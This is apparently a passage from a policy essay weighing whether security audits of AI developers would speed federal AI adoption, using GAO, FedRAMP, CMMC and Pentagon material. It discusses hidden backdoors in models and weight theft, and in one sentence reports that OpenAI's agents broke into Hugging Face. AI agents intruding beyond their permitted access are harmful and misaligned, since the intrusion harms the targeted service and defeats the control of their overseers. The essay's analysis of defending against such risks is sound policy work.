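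### What holds agencies back

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 12 agencies what made generative AI hard to use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports how many mentioned each difficulty:

| Difficulty | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policy | 10 |
| Access to computing and other technical resources | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
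| Hiring and training staff | 6 |
| Keeping rules on appropriate use up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false output | 5 |
| Data-security rules that may block research | 5 |
| Waiting for FedRAMP approval of cloud services | 3 |
| Not knowing how a model reaches its answers | 2 |

The difficulties the agencies reported fit the argument poorly. None is about who can copy a developer's weights, and three agencies complained that an existing security check took too long. The agencies that worried about false output did have trouble judging a risk, but they can measure much of it with their own tests. The Pentagon was one of two agencies that mentioned opaque models, and its officials said opacity could reduce users' confidence.

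However, the survey mostly reflects office work. At the 11 agencies that publish inventories of their AI, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, and 61% of the 282 were for internal support such as summarising reports. The Pentagon is exempt from publishing an inventory. Officials are also unlikely to name the theft of a model as an obstacle if no developer has told them about one. The survey is therefore much better evidence about chatbots in civilian offices than about the port analyst's secret network.

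GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases and found six common difficulties: too few experts, unclear data rights, slow purchasing, vague requirements, a lack of good tests, and pricing. A security audit wouldn't help with most of these. The Army, for instance, rejected targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle because the licences would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year.

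The shortage of experts is better evidence for the argument. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said they struggled to compare bids because they lacked technical expertise. An outside assessment could partly replace experts an agency can't hire. Small agencies might gain the most. Fortune cites Brookings research in which 11 small agencies accounted for 2% of reported federal AI uses in 2025, while five large ones accounted for more than half. Brookings blamed a "risk-averse culture" and low public trust, as well as shortages of staff and money. Credible audits might help with the risk aversion and low trust.

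The Pentagon is the clearest counterexample, since GenAI.mil gained well over a million users in nine months without any published audit of how the developers protect their model weights. Commanders may still be holding back from riskier uses, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Would a check tell an agency what it needs to know?

An outside check can reveal what a company leaves out of its own account. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* describes a 2022 review in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that all ten research contractors examined had broken the security rules.

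The Pentagon accepts a similar argument for software. Its instruction on AI-assisted programming, in force since 8 September, is meant to set a "security, accountability, and transparency baseline that enables teams to confidently adopt AI". Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test code, and must treat AI-generated code as unverified (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). These records cover what the Pentagon's own teams did with a model, so they wouldn't reveal how the developer trained it.

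A check speeds adoption only if it addresses the concern that is delaying an agency. A certificate that a model's weights can't be stolen won't reassure a commander who worries that the model will report ships that don't exist. A security audit is more likely to help with an authorising official who has already tested the model's accuracy and now worries about sabotage.

### Can one check serve many agencies?

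A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that FedRAMP's assessments of cloud services are adequate. The programme's authorisations rose from 49 in fiscal year 2024, as reported by MeriTalk, to 144 in fiscal year 2025, by FedRAMP's own count. But these figures don't show how many agencies relied on each authorisation.

Reuse seems difficult in practice. In June 2025, fourteen years after the programme began, FedRAMP (2025) still listed a guide to reusing authorisations among its planned projects. Companies can be reluctant too. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* notes that nobody in the pilot of a faster approval route was interested in reusing existing assessments, such as SOC 2, a common private-sector security audit.

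Agencies also share little of what they learn about AI. Officials at every agency in GAO's purchasing study said they had to work out on their own how to buy it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model for assessing disaster damage had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, but its officials didn't write this down for other offices. GAO recommended that the Pentagon, VA, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA) start collecting such lessons, and all four agreed.

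An audit of a developer's security should be easier to share than a test of its model. A test that uses port reports is a poor guide to how the model handles veterans' claims, but both customers depend on the same protection of the developer's main copy of the weights. GSA would be a sensible place to start, because in August 2025 it reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If GSA made an audit a condition of such agreements, every agency that used them could rely on the result.

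### Does adoption last longer after a check?

There is very little evidence that checks on developers would speed adoption. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for detecting suicide risk in 2023 because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the cost. The Pentagon moved away from Claude because of a dispute over contract terms. An audit of the model weights wouldn't have prevented either decision.

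Even a serious public failure may not interrupt adoption. ChatGPT Mil opened to the Pentagon's staff less than six weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI was already months old by then, so a new supplier might have had a harder time. A failure that caused soldiers' deaths could still lead to a sudden ban, and good checks would make such a failure less likely. This argument for checks is plausible, but there is no example to prove it.

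### The Pentagon's case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memo of 9 January that delay is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He directed the Pentagon to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion".

Hegseth also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He wants offices to quickly accept one another's authorisations to operate, which suggests they often don't. Air University quotes him as saying that barriers such as authorisations and testing "are now treated as operational risks".

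He has a point, because models improve so quickly that a six-month audit might approve a model that soldiers should already have replaced, and an enemy won't delay its own adoption during the audit. Using a model also reveals faults that testers didn't think to look for, and the memo calls for feedback from operators "within days not years".

But Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk, and his comparison leaves out theft. If a foreign service steals the weights, the enemy gets the same model and the Pentagon loses much of the lead that it took risks to gain. Feedback from operators is good for finding clumsy errors, but it probably won't reveal a backdoor that an adversary is saving for a war.

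The 30-day target limits which checks are practical. The second level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes months, so auditors couldn't start on release day and finish in time. They would have to examine the developer continuously and add a short review for each new model. Supporters would also want Congress to require audits, because the Barrier Removal Board could waive an audit required only by Pentagon policy.

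### How long do existing checks take, and what do they cost?

FedRAMP has shown that a slow check can become much faster. GSA (2025) reported that the average authorisation took about five weeks, down from more than a year. It credited less paperwork and more automation, so much of the old wait probably wasn't spent on inspection.

But the five weeks may leave out much of the work. FedRAMP (2025) described its improvement as a "final review time" of under 30 days, which wouldn't include the months a company may spend preparing. The new automated route, FedRAMP 20x, prioritizes AI services and is meant to approve some within two months, according to FedTech (2026). Its first pilot initially approved 12 of 26 submissions, all at the low-risk level. It is unclear whether automation would work as well for finding an exposed research cluster at an AI developer.

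GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the Pentagon's cost estimates for CMMC, its cybersecurity scheme for contractors. They range from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. For a small company, a first outside assessment at level 2 would cost about $102,000. Only about $31,000 of that goes to the assessor, and the rest is mostly the company's own time and preparation.

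Those estimates assume that the company already meets the standard. The Small Business Administration puts the total, with repairs and new equipment, at up to about $594,000. CSIS points out that critics often confuse the cost of an assessment with the cost of good security, which contractors have had to provide since 2017. The same distinction would apply to AI developers. If an audit led a company to spend $50 million protecting its weights, the Pentagon would benefit, even though the company would call the spending a cost of compliance.

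CMMC was also likely to have a backlog. By late 2025 it had 633 certified assessors, and ExecutiveGov put the number of contractors that needed level 2 certification at about 80,000. That is 126 contractors per assessor, or 42 a year on a three-year cycle, even if each assessor could work alone. GAO warned that the Pentagon hadn't documented how it would deal with a shortage. Audits of frontier developers wouldn't have a backlog like this, because there are so few companies to examine.

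### The Army's Project Gatekeeper

On 23 October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which lets software companies test their code against Army security standards before a contract is open for bids. A company uploads its code to a sealed environment and gets results almost immediately, while the usual authorisation process often takes months (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes. Companies currently need a Pentagon identity card to log in, but the Army plans to open the system to the public.

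David Wright, the chief architect at the Army's software centre, said the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements". That is believable, since the time saving comes from testing earlier and automatically. Gatekeeper is too new for anyone to know how much time it saves, and passing it doesn't guarantee a contract.

Gatekeeper would help a company that builds a tool around a frontier model much more than it would help anyone judge the model itself, because a code scanner can't search a model's weights for a backdoor or see who has access to the developer's servers. The Army plans to add frontier models to Gatekeeper to strengthen the tests, so its checks on other companies' software would depend partly on models whose developers it may not have checked.

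### A worked example

Some invented numbers show when an audit is worth the wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, such as a backdoor, and that the flaw would cost an agency $2 billion. An audit has a 60% chance of finding it in time to prevent the whole loss. On average, the audit averts:

0.05 × 0.60 × $2 billion = $60 million

If the audit costs $5 million and each month of delay costs the agency $20 million, the longest delay worth accepting is:

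($60 million − $5 million) / $20 million = 2.75 months

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change | Average loss averted | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | 2.75 months |
| The chance of a flaw is 1% | $12 million | 0.35 months |
| The audit finds only 20% of flaws | $20 million | 0.75 months |
| Each month of delay costs $50 million, as it might in a war | $60 million | 1.1 months |
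| Ten agencies split the fee | $60 million | 2.98 months |
| Only the most sensitive work waits, so delay costs $4 million a month | $60 million | 13.75 months |

Hegseth's position makes sense if flaws are rare and delay is very harmful. Someone who expects more flaws, or who would let routine work begin during the audit, should reach the opposite conclusion. Nobody has good figures for any of these quantities, so neither side can settle the argument by calculation.

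Splitting the fee barely matters to this agency, because its main cost is delay, but it matters much more to a small one. Suppose a small agency would lose $100 million from the same flaw and $1 million from each month of delay. The audit would avert an average of $3 million in losses, so the agency would not pay the $5 million fee alone. If ten such agencies paid $500,000 each, each would benefit as long as the audit delayed it by less than 2.5 months. Agencies that joined later could use the result without waiting.

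Timing matters even more for the large agency. Suppose the audit takes four months. If it starts after the agency has signed a contract, the delay costs $80 million and the agency ends up $25 million worse off. If it starts at the beginning of three months of negotiations, the agency waits only one extra month and comes out $35 million ahead. Auditing all three bidders would raise the fee to $15 million, but the agency would still gain $25 million. Agencies often have plenty of time to do this before signing. VA officials told GAO that approving a contract can take up to a year.

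Waiting also makes sense only if it prevents the harm. An agency that fears a backdoor has a good reason to keep the model off a secret network until the auditors finish. But waiting doesn't make it any harder for a spy to copy the developer's weights. The agency can usually start using the model while auditors check the developer's protection against theft, so that check needn't delay adoption much.

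### Small developers

A $1 million audit would cost 5% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 million, but only 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. The smaller developer might also have to pay before it knew whether it would win a contract. CSIS describes the same problem under CMMC, where established contractors have an advantage because their networks already comply. Expensive audits could therefore shrink the pool of suppliers that the Pentagon wants to expand.

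Exempting small developers would be a mistake, because a dangerous model stolen by a spy does as much harm whether it came from a small company or a large one. It would be better to base the requirement on what the model can do and have the government pay for some audits. CSIS suggests loans or grants to cover CMMC costs, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have programmes that can help.

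The rules would need to stop large contractors from imposing unnecessary requirements on their suppliers. Under CMMC, some main contractors demanded level 2 from small suppliers that didn't handle sensitive information, in case they did later. The AI equivalent would be requiring a full audit of a ten-person company that had only built a search box on top of Gemini. Google holds the model's weights, not that company, so auditors should examine Google instead.

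### False confidence

A certificate is only as reliable as the people who issue it. The Pentagon's inspector general examined how the department authorised outside CMMC assessors, and recommended checking employment records to confirm that the firms employed certified assessors and revoking the authorisation of any firm whose quality-control lead wasn't certified. GAO warned that frequent waivers could also undermine CMMC's purpose of verifying that companies follow the rules.

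A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes an agency careless. In the example above, suppose the agency's own tests would have had a 20% chance of finding the flaw. It then buys a quick audit with only a 10% chance and, reassured by the certificate, cancels its tests. The change in the average loss averted is:

0.05 × (0.10 − 0.20) × $2 billion = −$10 million

An agency that has paid for an audit could still keep its own tests, whatever the certificate says. Auditors could help by prominently listing what they didn't examine. An official who reads that nobody searched the model for backdoors is less likely to cancel the only tests that might find one.
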